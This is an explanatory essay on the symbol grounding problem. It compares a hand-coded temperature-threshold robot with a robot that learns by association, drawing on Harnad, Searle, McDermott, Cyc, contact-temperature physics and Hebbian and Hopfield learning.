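# Grounding human concepts in machines: the example of heat

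## The symbol grounding problem

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a machine, such as words and variable names, can mean something to the machine as well as to the people who build and use it. For example, two robots at a kitchen stove might each reach toward a lit burner and say "hot". The threshold robot stores a thermometer's reading in a variable called "temperature", and a rule written by its programmer makes it say "hot" whenever the reading passes 60. The learning robot has no such rule. It has learned which signals, actions and words go together by touching many things, pulling its arm back from some of them, detecting the red glow of burners with its camera and picking up the word "hot" on its microphone. Both robots say the same word, so if one means heat by it and the other doesn't, the difference must lie in their internal processes or in how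 they acquired them.

A symbol here is a token whose shape has no natural tie to what it stands for. The word "hot" does not resemble heat, and the French word "chaud" works just as well. A concept is whatever inside a system lets it sort, predict and act on one kind of thing, such as hot things. A representation is an internal state that the rest of the system uses in place of the thing it stands for. Grounding is the connection that makes a symbol about something in the world without an outside reader to interpret it.

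The simplest way for a network to represent things is to give each one its own unit, which *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls a local representation. The threshold robot's variable is close to this. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity over many units represents each thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. The learning robot's network works this way, so no single unit in it represents heat. Such a network can also learn a new concept without a spare unit, because slight changes to many connections can create a new stable pattern.

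Temperature is the physical quantity a thermometer measures. Felt heat is what people report when something feels hot or cold, and it depends on more than temperature. For example, Ho (2017) notes in *Material recognition based on thermal cues* that metal generally feels colder than wood when both are at room temperature.

### What counts as a symbol system

The standard statement of the problem comes from a psychologist, Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. His target was a view that had dominated cognitive science for some decades, that the mind is a symbol system and thinking is the manipulation of symbols. To argue with it he needed an exact account of what a symbol system is, and he assembled one from the theory of computation and from the view's own defenders. It has eight parts:

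1. There is a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as scratches on paper or events in a computer.
2. Explicit rules govern what happens to the tokens.
3. The rules are themselves tokens or strings of tokens.
4. The rules work purely on the shape of the tokens, never on their meaning.
5. What the rules do is combine and recombine tokens.
6. Some tokens are atoms.
7. Others are composite strings.
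8. A person can systematically assign a meaning to the whole system, including every token, string and rule.

A household safety program might have the tokens STOVE, HOT and AVOID and a rule that puts AVOID next to any token that has HOT next to it. Someone could replace HOT with G47 throughout and the program would run as before, because the rules match only the shapes of tokens (part 4). A reader who knows what the tokens stand for can still interpret every line as a truth about stoves (part 8). Harnad half-seriously suggests training computers in Chinese code, so that programmers who cannot read it stop overestimating how much the machine understands.

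For Harnad, a symbolic system must follow explicit rules, not just behave in accordance with them, a distinction he borrows from Wittgenstein. A thermostat turns the furnace on below 70 degrees and off above it, but that rule isn't written anywhere in the thermostat. The threshold robot's rule is written in its program as a string of tokens, but one rule isn't enough. Harnad treats being symbolic as a property of a whole system whose parts recombine, so "hot" in the threshold robot is a symbol only to the extent that the rest of the program can do other things with it, such as join it to "stove" or "not".

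Thermostats had already come up in this debate. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), the philosopher John Searle quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy as writing that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replies, without argument, that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, and that a theory that denies this is thereby refuted. His reply won't persuade anyone who already agrees with McCarthy, but it shows that he wanted a theory of meaning to distinguish minds from devices that are merely convenient to describe in mental terms.

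### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

Searle's main argument in the same paper is the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him sheets of Chinese writing, and the rulebook tells him which Chinese shapes to hand back in response to which others. He goes by shape alone, which is all that "formal" means in the phrase "formal symbol". Unknown to him, the sheets contain stories and questions about them, and what he hands back are the answers. Even if the rulebook is so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program doesn't make the computer understand Chinese either. Any meaning the symbols have is in the heads of the people who write the program and read the output.

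Searle first takes up the reply that the man is only one part of a system, along with the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that a second subsystem, which does understand Chinese, now runs inside him. Searle says this begs the question, but he may be begging it too, since he relies on the man's own report that nothing in him understands.

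Harnad accepts Searle's conclusion and describes the meaning of the symbols as "parasitic" on the meanings in our heads, like the meaning of the words in a book. His own example, which has two versions, depends much less on intuitions about understanding. In the second-language version, someone has to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. They look up unknown characters and keep finding more unknown characters, without ever arriving at what anything means. This is hard but perhaps possible. Cryptologists have managed something like it with ancient scripts, though Harnad thinks they could only do so because they already had a first language and knowledge of the world. In the first-language version, the learner has no other language, and the dictionary is again the only source of information. Harnad thinks this is impossible, and says it is the version that resembles the position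 of a purely symbolic machine.

Dictionary definitions of heat can be circular. A small dictionary might define "hot" as "having a high temperature", "temperature" as "degree of heat", and "heat" as "the quality of being hot". Someone who knows none of the three words can't learn them from these definitions alone. In this case, learning one of the words some other way is enough. For example, a reader who has learned "hot" at a stove can work out "heat" from its definition, and then "temperature".

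In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, calculated how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. They treated each dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from every defining word to the word it defines. They called a set of words a grounding set if a reader who knows them can learn all the others by looking them up in the right order. Such a set must contain at least one word from every loop of definitions. They first removed the words that appear in no definition, then repeatedly removed any word used only to define words already removed, until none were left to remove. The remaining words made up 7 or 8 percent of two learners' dictionaries and 12 percent of two larger ones. The smallest grounding sets were about 1 percent of a dictionary.

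This idealised analysis ignores grammar and uses only the first meaning of each word, so a real learner would probably need more. Still, the result makes the problem look more tractable than the merry-go-round suggests, since a machine would have to connect only a small part of its vocabulary directly to the world. Each dictionary also has a huge number of different smallest sets, so hardly any particular word has to be in the grounded part. "Hot" could be learned by touch or defined using other words learned that way.

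Harnad adds in a footnote that the learner would be no better off with the whole of Chinese literature than with the dictionary. The current dispute over language models stems from that remark. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes these models as circumventing the grounding problem without solving it.

### Harnad's proposal, with heat in place of the horse

Defenders of the symbolic view argued that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad objects that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem. If a ready-made symbol system only needed sensors to pick out hot things, a theory of cognition would have little left to explain. (Searle thought that sensors and motors would not supply understanding in any case.) Harnad instead starts with what people can do when they encounter a thing, and asks what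 would have to be inside them for them to do it.

Harnad distinguishes discriminating from identifying. To discriminate is to judge whether two inputs differ and by how much. To identify is to name an input, and so to treat it as a member of a category. A cook who touches two pans and can tell which is hotter is discriminating, while a cook who touches one pan and says "hot" is identifying. Someone can discriminate between things without knowing what they are.

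Harnad proposes that discrimination relies on iconic representations, which are internal analog copies of what the senses receive. In his example of the horse, the copies would preserve the shapes that horses cast on the retina. For heat, the nearest equivalent is the curve of skin temperature during a touch. Ho describes how skin temperature drops sharply when people touch aluminium, glass, acrylic or foam and then changes more slowly, with a different curve for each material. A copy that kept the shape of the curve would be an icon of the touch. The system can compare two touches by superimposing their icons and registering the mismatch, without anyone inside it having to interpret them.

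Icons can't do the naming as well, because they don't determine which touches count as hot. Suppose the learning robot stored a copy of every touch it had ever made. A new touch would resemble thousands of these to some degree, some from things people call hot and some from things they call warm, and the curves blend into one another with no gap where "hot" stops. The robot would still have to find out which copies belong to the category. Harnad allows that icons might be enough in a world where every category was clearly separated from its neighbours, but not all categories in our world are.

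Heat adds a difficulty that is less clear in the horse example. *Cold and heavy* explains that hot metal in a sauna feels burning hot, while wood does not, because metal warms the skin faster. A robot that sorts things by temperature has to ignore this difference between the two warming curves, while one that sorts them by whether they will burn someone has to use it. The right part of the icon to keep depends on the category, so a robot can't select it just by copying the icon more faithfully.

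Harnad adds categorical representations, which are what remains of an icon after a detector has removed everything except the invariant features, the ones that reliably separate members of the category from whatever they might be confused with. Some detectors may be innate, but he expects most to be learned, since evolution could hardly have anticipated every category people would need. The horse detector is probably learned, but the innate share is larger for heat. *TRP Channels in Skin Biology and Pathophysiology* describes TRPV1, a channel in pain-sensing nerve cells that painfully hot temperatures, above 42 °C, activate. Capsaicin, the pungent ingredient of chili peppers, also activates it, which is likely why chili seems hot. The innate detector therefore groups a cold chili salsa with scalding soup, and people have to learn further features to tell them apart. Harnad's account allows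 for this because he treats features as provisional. People might first identify what they call "gold" by its shiny yellow look, then come across fool's gold and need better features, but "gold" would still have been the right word all along.

On Harnad's account, neither kind of representation means anything yet. An icon of a stove doesn't mean the stove, just as a photograph in a camera doesn't. A detector attached to the word "hot" responds reliably near hot things, but Harnad calls a collection of such names "an inert taxonomy". This applies to the learning robot as much as to the threshold robot. If the learning robot has learned only to output "hot" at the right moments, it has a label. That label isn't the statement "this is hot", because the robot has nothing that corresponds to "this" or "is".

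Once a system has learned to sense things and then to name them, it can combine these grounded names into descriptions, and only then does it have symbols in the full sense. Harnad's example is "zebra" = "horse" & "stripes". A similar example for heat is "ember" = "coal" & "hot". Someone who had never come across an ember, but had learned to identify coal and hot things, could recognise one from the description alone. "Ember" gets its grounding from "coal" and "hot", and with a few logical words such as "not", "and" and "all", the rest of the vocabulary can be grounded in the same way.

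Harnad points out that the scheme so far doesn't explain how a system finds the invariant features. He gives this job to neural networks, or "connectionism" in the language of the time, because he considers them good at learning patterns from examples. The network receives icons together with feedback about the correct names, and it adjusts the weights on features and combinations of features until it stops confusing hot things with the rest. Harnad doesn't think networks are enough on their own, because as he saw them in 1990, they could connect names to things but could not combine the names by rule. He proposes a hybrid in which networks connect names to things, which symbol systems could not do alone, and a symbol system combines the names.

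One old objection is that the invariants don't exist. Its usual source is Wittgenstein's discussion of games, in which he argues that no single feature is shared by everything people call a game. The same argument could be made about the heat of a burner, a fever and a summer afternoon. Harnad replies that people do sort things successfully by their senses, so the features must exist, and that nobody has looked for them properly. This reply works if an "invariant" can be any rule that sorts correctly, however complicated, but it is less convincing if an invariant must be something simple that all the members share. Neural networks have since become very good at sorting photographs into named classes, which supports Harnad's choice of mechanism but doesn't settle how simple the features are.

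Harnad ends with a formal test, whether the system meets the eight criteria, and a behavioural test, whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. If it passes both, he says, its meanings belong to the system and no longer depend on an interpreter. He grants that this doesn't guarantee subjective meaning, so the machine might still have no experience of heat. People often forget that he sees grounding as a problem only for those who want to model a mind. An engineer who only wants a machine to shut off the stove in time doesn't need its symbols to mean anything to the machine, although Harnad suspects that grounded robots would perform better.

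### Putting a concept in, or letting it form

That suspicion rests on how programs with hand-written knowledge tended to fail. They would behave sensibly for a while and then give an answer implying, for example, that a telephone vanishes once the caller hangs up and leaves the room. Harnad argues that the programmer has to guess every contingency in advance, and that each added rule, like a dictionary definition, only relates symbols to other symbols. Hinton and colleagues similarly warn that people who wire a network by hand can easily think they understand it because they put all the knowledge in, but that this understanding can often be illusory.

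*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) presents a more philosophical version of the worry. A system's meanings are either built in or acquired. If the system thinks by manipulating symbols that already have meaning, that thinking can't have given them their meaning, so they must have had it from the start. Harnad avoids this conclusion by starting with icons and detectors, which aren't symbolic.

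All of this suggests that a concept of heat that a person puts into a machine differs from one the machine forms from its own signals. The claim looks plausible if it is about performance, and experiments can test it. Whether the two concepts differ in meaning is harder to assess. Harnad's scheme weakens the case that they do, because it lets innate detectors ground a name as well as learned ones, and it isn't clear why a heat detector installed by evolution should count when one installed by a programmer does not.

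## A hand-written temperature variable and what it leaves out

The threshold robot's whole concept of heat fits in a few lines of code. Suppose the robot has a sensor in its fingertip whose voltage rises as it gets warmer. To calibrate it, the programmer dips the fingertip in ice water, where the sensor gives 0.50 volts, and then in boiling water, where it gives 1.50 volts. The straight line through these two points converts any voltage to degrees Celsius:

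temperature = 100 × (voltage − 0.50)

When the robot touches a pan and the voltage settles at 1.30, the program stores 80 in the variable "temperature". Because 80 is above the threshold of 60, the next line labels the pan HOT. The rules that then pull back the arm or say "hot", for example, use only this label, so the robot reacts the same way to a pan at 61 °C and a pan at 300 °C.

This simple program has advantages. It measures temperature far more precisely than a person can by touch. If the robot is too cautious, the programmer can change 60 to 70 and know exactly which pans it will now treat differently. The learning robot has no such number to change, because its concept is spread over many connections.

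The program's actions are also easy to explain. The robot pulled back its arm because the pan had the label HOT, and the pan had that label because 80 is more than 60. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus want all important AI systems to offer explanations like this. Their paper *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have. The first is explanation, which means that repeated "why" questions should eventually lead to basic facts with known sources.

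### The renaming test

The English names that make such a program readable can also make it look more knowledgeable than it is. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized "wishful mnemonics", his term for naming a piece of a program after what the programmer hopes it will do. He admitted to the mistakes he was ridiculing (Paine, 2009). Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be convinced that G0034 does some part of understanding.

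His test is to put arbitrary names in key places and ask whether the programmer still admires the program. He tried it on a semantic network, a set of named nodes joined by named links. One line, IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), represented happiness as a state of mind. Renaming STATE-OF-MIND turns it into IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott says "looks much more dubious". In *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky (2007), an AI safety researcher, replaces every name. He writes, "If you delete the suggestive English names, they don't grow back." Nobody could tell whether G1071(G1072, G1073) is about happiness, apples or hamburgers.

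The same test works on five invented rules for the kitchen robot:

| Rule | As written | With the names replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IF temperature > 60 THEN HOT(object) | IF G1 > 60 THEN G2(x) |
| 2 | IF HOT(object) THEN pull-back(arm) | IF G2(x) THEN G3(G4) |
| 3 | IF HOT(object) AND FOOD(object) THEN wait(600) | IF G2(x) AND G5(x) THEN G6(600) |
| 4 | IF BURNER(object) AND LIT(object) THEN HOT(object) | IF G7(x) AND G8(x) THEN G2(x) |
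| 5 | IS-A(HEAT, ENERGY) | G9(G10, G11) |

On paper, the right-hand column could be about almost anything, but in the running robot G1 still gets its value from the fingertip. Someone who had never seen the original names could hold a lighter near the fingertip, watch G1 rise, see the arm pull back once G1 passed 60, and work out roughly what G1 and G2 stand for. Rules 1 and 2 therefore pass the test fairly well. Rules 3 and 4 pass only if something in the robot detects food and lit burners. If the programmer typed in a list of foods, nobody could recover the name FOOD by watching the sensors.

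Rule 5 fails McDermott's test completely. No sensor sets its names and no other rule uses them, so deleting it wouldn't change what the robot does. McDermott was attacking networks made up of lines like this one. His test shows that the sensor and the arm connect the program to the world and that the word "temperature" adds nothing to that connection, though it doesn't rule out every hand-written variable.

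A reader objected in a comment under Yudkowsky's essay that such tokens usually appear in many facts, which can help to identify them. If the network also contained the facts that waves produce interference patterns and that light does too, someone could recover a lost "light is waves". This is close to the view that relations among symbols can give them meaning, and it is a fair objection to a test that uses only a single line. But that person, like the cryptologists in Harnad's discussion of the Chinese dictionary, already knows a lot about the world that the program does not.

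The essay's second test is whether a system could regenerate a piece of knowledge after someone deleted it. A program that can add can work out again that seven plus six is thirteen, but one that only stores the fact needs a person to retype it. The threshold robot couldn't regenerate its most important number, 60, because nothing in its program connects that number to burns, melted fingertips or anything else that would make it the right threshold. If the programmer fits a heat-proof hand that is safe up to 200 °C, the robot will still avoid pans it could now lift. A robot that had set its own threshold from touches that damaged it could set a new one the same way, as long as it still had its damage signal and its way of learning.

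People also fail this test for most of what they know. Few could work out from scratch that light is a wave, and Yudkowsky isn't sure he could reinvent the idea of mathematical proof. The test is more useful as a measure of degree, and he says it gets stricter the more knowledge someone deletes.

### Two objects at 80 °C

Suppose the number in the variable is perfectly accurate. It still differs from what a person would feel. A thermometer probe is small and has no heat source of its own, so it soon reaches the temperature of whatever it touches. A fingertip is large by comparison and blood keeps warming it. When skin touches a pan, the surface where they meet goes almost at once to a temperature somewhere between the two:

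T = (e1·T1 + e2·T2) / (e1 + e2)

Here T1 and T2 are the temperatures of the skin and the object before they touch, and e1 and e2 are their thermal effusivities. Effusivity is the square root of the product of conductivity, density and specific heat, and it measures how readily a material exchanges heat at its surface.

The formula follows from requiring the heat leaving the object to equal the heat entering the skin. If the surface of a thick body suddenly changes to temperature T, the heat flow into it per unit area after time t is e × (T − its starting temperature) / √(πt). When the two flows are set equal, √(πt) cancels, leaving e1·(T − T1) = e2·(T2 − T), and solving for T gives the formula. The result does not depend on t, so the contact temperature stays constant for as long as the assumptions hold.

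Typical values for the materials are:

| Material | Conductivity, W/(m·K) | Density, kg/m³ | Specific heat, J/(kg·K) | Effusivity, J/(m²·K·√s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 0.37 | 1,100 | 3,400 | about 1,200 |
| Wood | 0.15 | 600 | 1,700 | about 400 |
| Aluminium | 237 | 2,700 | 900 | about 24,000 |

With skin at 33 °C and a wooden spoon at 80 °C, the contact temperature is (1,200 × 33 + 400 × 80) / 1,600, or about 45 °C. For an aluminium pan at 80 °C, it is (1,200 × 33 + 24,000 × 80) / 25,200, or about 78 °C. The effusivity of wood varies, but values from 300 to 500 give only 42 to 47 °C. The aluminium also sends nearly four times as much heat into the skin in the first moments, because the heat flow is proportional to how far the contact temperature is above 33 °C.

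The threshold robot labels both objects HOT. It does worse with an aluminium pan at 58 °C, which is below its threshold but has a contact temperature of about 57 °C. It will therefore warn people about the spoon and hand them the pan, which would hurt more and burn them sooner. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because any threshold low enough to label the pan HOT does the same to the spoon, which has a higher temperature but feels cooler. The formula also explains why metal feels colder than wood in the same room, as Ho observed. At 20 °C, the contact temperature is about 21 °C for aluminium and 30 °C for wood.

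The formula assumes that both bodies are uniform inside, touch perfectly, and are thick enough for heat not to reach the far side. It also ignores blood flow. These simplifications are reasonable for about a second when skin touches a solid pan, because heat travels only a few tenths of a millimetre into the skin in that time. They are badly wrong for kitchen foil. A loose sheet of foil at 80 °C holds about a thirtieth as much heat per degree as the thin layer of skin it warms, so the foil quickly cools to near skin temperature. The formula predicts 78 °C because it treats the foil as thick aluminium. Real surfaces are also rough, and air trapped between them usually makes the contact milder than the formula predicts.

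### How people sense heat

The contact temperature comes closer to felt heat than the object's temperature does, but people don't sense it directly either. The skin has separate nerve endings for warmth and cold. Warm receptors fire faster as the skin warms above about 30 °C, and cold receptors fire faster as it cools below that. Both respond most strongly to change and fire more slowly once the temperature holds steady. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold for a minute, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. Some cold receptors also start firing again above about 45 °C, so a hot point touching certain spots on the skin can feel cold.

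Like the capsaicin in chili, the thermal grill illusion can make people feel burning when nothing is hot enough to hurt them. The grill is a row of bars, alternately warm at about 40 °C and cool at about 20 °C. Neither temperature hurts on its own, but people who lay a hand across the bars often feel a painful burning. One explanation is that the brain normally uses signals from cool skin to suppress a pain signal, and the warm bars weaken the cool signals so that the pain signal gets through. The robot would not label the grill HOT under any reasonable threshold on the temperature of the bars, since even the warmest bar is cooler than a hot bath.

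Van Westen (2023), in *The Philosophy of Temperature Perception*, says he chose the subject because he expected a simple sense that gives access to a single physical quantity. He found that people have a complex system for keeping the body at a safe temperature and preventing tissue damage, rather than thermometers in the skin. Two prominent philosophical papers had argued that this system doesn't represent temperature at all. On another view, the heat exchange model, people perceive how fast heat flows between the body and its surroundings.

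Van Westen rejects both views and argues that people do represent the temperatures of the inside of the body, the skin and objects. He holds that what a state represents depends on how the wider system uses it, so a system can represent temperature without measuring it accurately. The dispute matters for the program because the programmer would store a different number under each view. The threshold robot stores an object's temperature, whereas on the heat exchange model a variable for felt heat should store a rate of heat flow.

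Van Westen also argues that thermal pain signals a disturbance of the body's balance, and that such a disturbance is bad in itself. In the robot, rule 2 substitutes for this badness. The arm pulls back because a programmer wrote that it should, and changing one word of the rule would make the robot reach for hot pans.

The robot can still be right about temperature. But the gap between temperature and felt heat matters when the robot has to predict what will hurt someone, or understand a diner who says a lukewarm curry is too hot.

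### Adding more rules

A defender of hand-written rules can accept all of this and write a better program, one that looks up effusivities in a table, computes the contact temperature and applies the threshold to that. This gives the right order for the spoon and the pan. Foil, rough surfaces and long touches would still need exceptions, but a simulation of heat flowing through the skin and the object would cover thickness, air gaps and time together, using one equation that physicists have known for two centuries. A further model could turn the result into receptor activity. The defender's reply seems right for this kind of failure, because the world is regular and someone can write the regularity down.

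The simulation still needs to be told what each object is made of. A painted aluminium handle can look just like a plastic one, and more rules about appearances would only help up to a point. Touch could settle it. If the robot had a heated fingertip and measured the contact temperature, it could turn the formula round and calculate the object's effusivity:

e2 = e1·(T − T1) / (T2 − T)

For the wooden spoon this gives 1,200 × 11.75 / 35.25 = 400, the correct value. The programmer could write this line by hand, but it is useless without the heated fingertip, which provides the missing signal from the object. No rules about the old signals could have supplied it.

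Heat is also an unusually favourable case because physics has an exact theory of it, but most of what people know about hot things isn't in that theory. They know that a pan just off the stove is probably hot even if it looks cold, that steam can scald your hand when you lift a lid, and that a parent who says "careful, it's hot" wants a child to keep away. McDermott (1987), in *A critique of pure reason*, recounts that in 1978 Patrick Hayes proposed an all-out effort to write common-sense knowledge like this in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some".

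### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat made by far the largest attempt, a project called Cyc that he began in 1984 and led until his death in 2023. Its staff wrote down facts so obvious that no textbook contains them, in a logical language that a program could reason with. Examples in *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) include that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter but half a table isn't a table. By then the project had taken about a hundred person-years and had roughly 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms.

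Cyc went on growing for decades. Tsai (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, quotes Yuxi Liu's archival history of the same name, which gives totals of about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat planned for Cyc to start learning for itself, by reading texts and running experiments, once people had entered enough knowledge. He repeatedly predicted that this was close, but Liu says it never happened. Liu also reports that Cyc never performed on public benchmarks, and that its known commercial uses rely on standard methods that larger companies also offer.

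The project did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged possible insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other years earlier, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. The example shows what common-sense rules can add, but someone had already put the relevant facts into symbols. The chart gave Cyc names and seats, whereas a robot in a kitchen gets voltages and camera pixels.

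Opinions of the project differ, though few people think it achieved what Lenat hoped for. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus says that many who know of Cyc write it off as a failure, but he admires Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram never managed to use Cyc. In *Logic, Math and AI*, he calls it "a magnificent experiment" that showed the need for frameworks beyond logic alone.

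Lenat was still defending the approach in the year he died. Lenat and Marcus concede that reasoning becomes much too slow when a logical language can express everything English can, but say Cyc has ways around this. They propose combining Cyc with language models, whose answers are fluent but unreliable. They list sensing temperature among the things an AI might have to do, but add that many applications need little or no contact with the physical world. That is true of insider dealing but not of a robot that has to avoid burning people.

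Cyc is weaker evidence than its size suggests. It was one project with one design, outsiders could rarely examine it, and its failure to become a general intelligence doesn't show that its rules were wrong. A rule saying that pans stay hot for a while after cooking would be correct and useful. But Cyc's record does count against the hope that enough rules of this kind will produce a system that no longer needs people to write them, because people were still writing rules after 2,000 person-years of work.

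### What rules can and can't repair

A missing fact or a wrong threshold is easy to fix once someone notices it, but that usually happens only after the robot has made a mistake. Mitchell says that the expert systems of the 1980s, which ran on rules taken from human specialists, often failed in new situations because the specialists relied on common sense they weren't aware of using. A cook asked for rules about hot things might mention pans and ovens but forget that a spoon left in a pan gets hot too.

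Learning from examples doesn't automatically avoid this. Mitchell adds that neural networks are also brittle, because they often learn shortcuts that give the right answers in training and fail elsewhere. A network trained only on electric stoves might learn that hot things glow red, and fail to recognize that a black iron pan is hot. If the learning robot does better, it is because it can keep touching things and correcting itself, which a network that has stopped learning can't do.

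Adding more rules also doesn't justify the threshold. The programmer could add a rule saying that 60 °C is the limit because the fingertip softens at 70 °C, but 70 is another number that only a person can check. To end this regress, the program has to get its threshold from what happens to the robot. For example, a rule could lower the threshold whenever a touch damages the fingertip and raise it slowly after harmless touches. A person would still have written the rule and chosen damage as the signal, but the threshold would come from the robot's own history of touching things.

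## How a concept of heat forms from associations between signals

The learning robot has a rule that strengthens or weakens the links between its channels each time it touches something, but it has no code about heat. A channel is one stream of signals, such as a skin thermometer, a camera feature, a motor command or a heard word. The simplest such rule is Hebbian learning, which strengthens links between units that are active at the same time.

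The psychologist Donald Hebb published the idea in a 1949 book. Brown (2020), in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, traces it to Hebb's 1932 master's thesis on reflexes. According to the thesis, an excited neuron comes to send more of its activity to neurons that are already active and less to inactive ones. Hebb's book also introduced the cell assembly, a group of neurons linked so strongly that activity in some spreads to the rest. Brown thinks the assembly may be Hebb's most important contribution, although the learning rule is better known.

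### Four touches

Suppose the robot has six channels: skin warming, infrared glow, the word "hot", vapour, a damage signal and the withdrawal of its arm. A channel has the value +1 when its signal is present and −1 when it is absent. Each of the 15 pairs of channels has a link, which starts at 0 and changes with every event:

new link = old link + (value of one channel × value of the other)

A link therefore goes up by 1 when its two channels agree and down by 1 when they differ.

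The robot first touches a hot stove with a pot boiling on it. All six signals are present, so every link becomes 1. Suppose the robot later feels warming from a loaf of bread but has no information yet from the other five channels, which are at 0. Warming sends each of them its own value times the link between them, so the glow, the word "hot", the damage signal and the withdrawal all get equal support. The robot pulls its arm away from the loaf because its links don't distinguish heat from harm.

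Next it touches dry ice, which is frozen carbon dioxide at about −78 °C. Its skin doesn't warm, its camera detects no glow and nobody says "hot", but it does detect vapour and damage, and it pulls back. The first three channels now form one group and the last three another. For convenience, these are the heat channels and the harm channels, though vapour belongs with harm only because of what this robot happens to have touched. Two more touches complete the example:

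| Touch | Heat channels | Harm channels | Links within each group | Links between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot stove | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dry ice | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cold, safe metal | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Warm radiator | +1 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

After the dry ice, warming alone sends 2 each to the glow and the word "hot" and nothing to the harm channels, so the robot can now say "hot" without pulling back. After the cold metal, warming sends 3 to each of the other heat channels and 1 to each harm channel, so some of the old connection between heat and harm has returned.

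A piece of metal that is neither hot nor harmful still strengthens the link between heat and harm, because absent signals count as −1, and −1 times −1 is +1. An event with all six signals absent therefore changes the links exactly as a second hot stove would. The physicist John Hopfield (1982) points out the same symmetry in a larger network with this rule in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*: whenever a pattern is stable, so is its opposite. The symmetry makes some sense, because two things being absent together is also evidence that they go together.

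Touching the warm radiator removes the link between heat and harm. The link between a heat channel and a harm channel equals the number of touches on which heat and harm agreed minus the number on which they differed. After a thousand touches of hot stoves alone, every link would be 1,000, and heat and harm would be as hard to separate as after the first touch. The robot therefore needs a varied and reasonably balanced set of touches.

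### Completing a pattern

A network like this can complete a pattern from part of it. Suppose that after its first three touches, before it has touched the radiator, the robot feels warming (+1) but gets no damage signal (−1). The channels for glow and the word "hot" each receive 3 × 1 from warming and 1 × −1 from damage, for a total of 2. The channels for vapour and withdrawal each receive 1 × 1 + 3 × −1 = −2. If each channel takes the sign of what it receives, the robot says "hot" and leaves its arm where it is. This is the right response to a hot, harmless object, even though the robot has never touched one. The robot could not have completed the pattern after touching only the stove, because every link was 1 and the two signals would have cancelled out.

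Cues can also provide too little evidence. After three touches, warming alone sends a small positive total to the harm channels, so a strict rule of "turn on if the total is above zero" would turn them all on. To avoid this, the robot would need either the radiator as a second cue or some way of treating a total of 1 as a weaker expectation than a total of 3.

Hopfield explains why such a network settles at all. He gives each state of the network a number called its energy, which is low when channels with positive links agree:

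E = − (sum over all pairs of link × value × value)

When a channel takes the sign of what it receives, E either falls or stays the same, so the network must eventually reach a state where no single change can lower E. For example, suppose the robot has had three touches and now leans on a radiator while its camera misses the glow. With warming and "hot" at +1 and the other four channels at −1, E is −3. The glow channel receives 3 + 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 3 and turns on, which corrects the camera's mistake and lowers E to −9. No channel changes after that. Hopfield's own example is a stored reference to a physics article by Kramers and Wannier, which an ideal memory could retrieve from "& Wannier, (1941)" or even from the misspelling "Vannier".

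*Hot Coffee Associative Memory* describes a small network that completes patterns about drinks. Turning on "cold" and "coke" brings up temperatures around 5 degrees, and turning on 35 degrees and "coffee" brings up "warm". The word depends on both the drink and the temperature, whereas the threshold robot uses a single cut-off at 60. But the builders set the connections themselves, so the network shows only that connections can store this kind of knowledge, which a programmer could also have put in a table.

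The concept of heat is spread across several links in the six-channel network. If someone cut the link between warming and the word "hot" after the fourth touch, warming would still turn on the glow, which would then turn on the word. Each link also combines contributions from different touches. After three touches, the link between warming and damage is 1 − 1 + 1, and the total doesn't show which touch contributed what. Still, each channel has one fixed role, so the representation is only partly distributed. A fully distributed one usually needs units that no sensor controls directly.

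### Learning from prediction errors

Hebb's rule counts what occurs together and ignores whether something else already accounts for it. Most neural networks today learn from prediction errors instead. The network predicts a signal, compares the prediction with what happens and changes each link in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In the simplest case:

change in link = rate × (actual value − predicted value) × input

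Suppose the robot predicts damage by multiplying warming and vapour each by the strength of its link to damage, then adding the results. On the stove, the dry ice and the cold metal, damage occurred exactly when there was vapour. If the robot repeatedly corrects its errors on these three touches, the strength of the vapour link approaches 1 and that of the warming link approaches 0, because those values leave no error. This removes the connection between warming and damage that Hebb's rule left after the same three touches, even without the radiator example.

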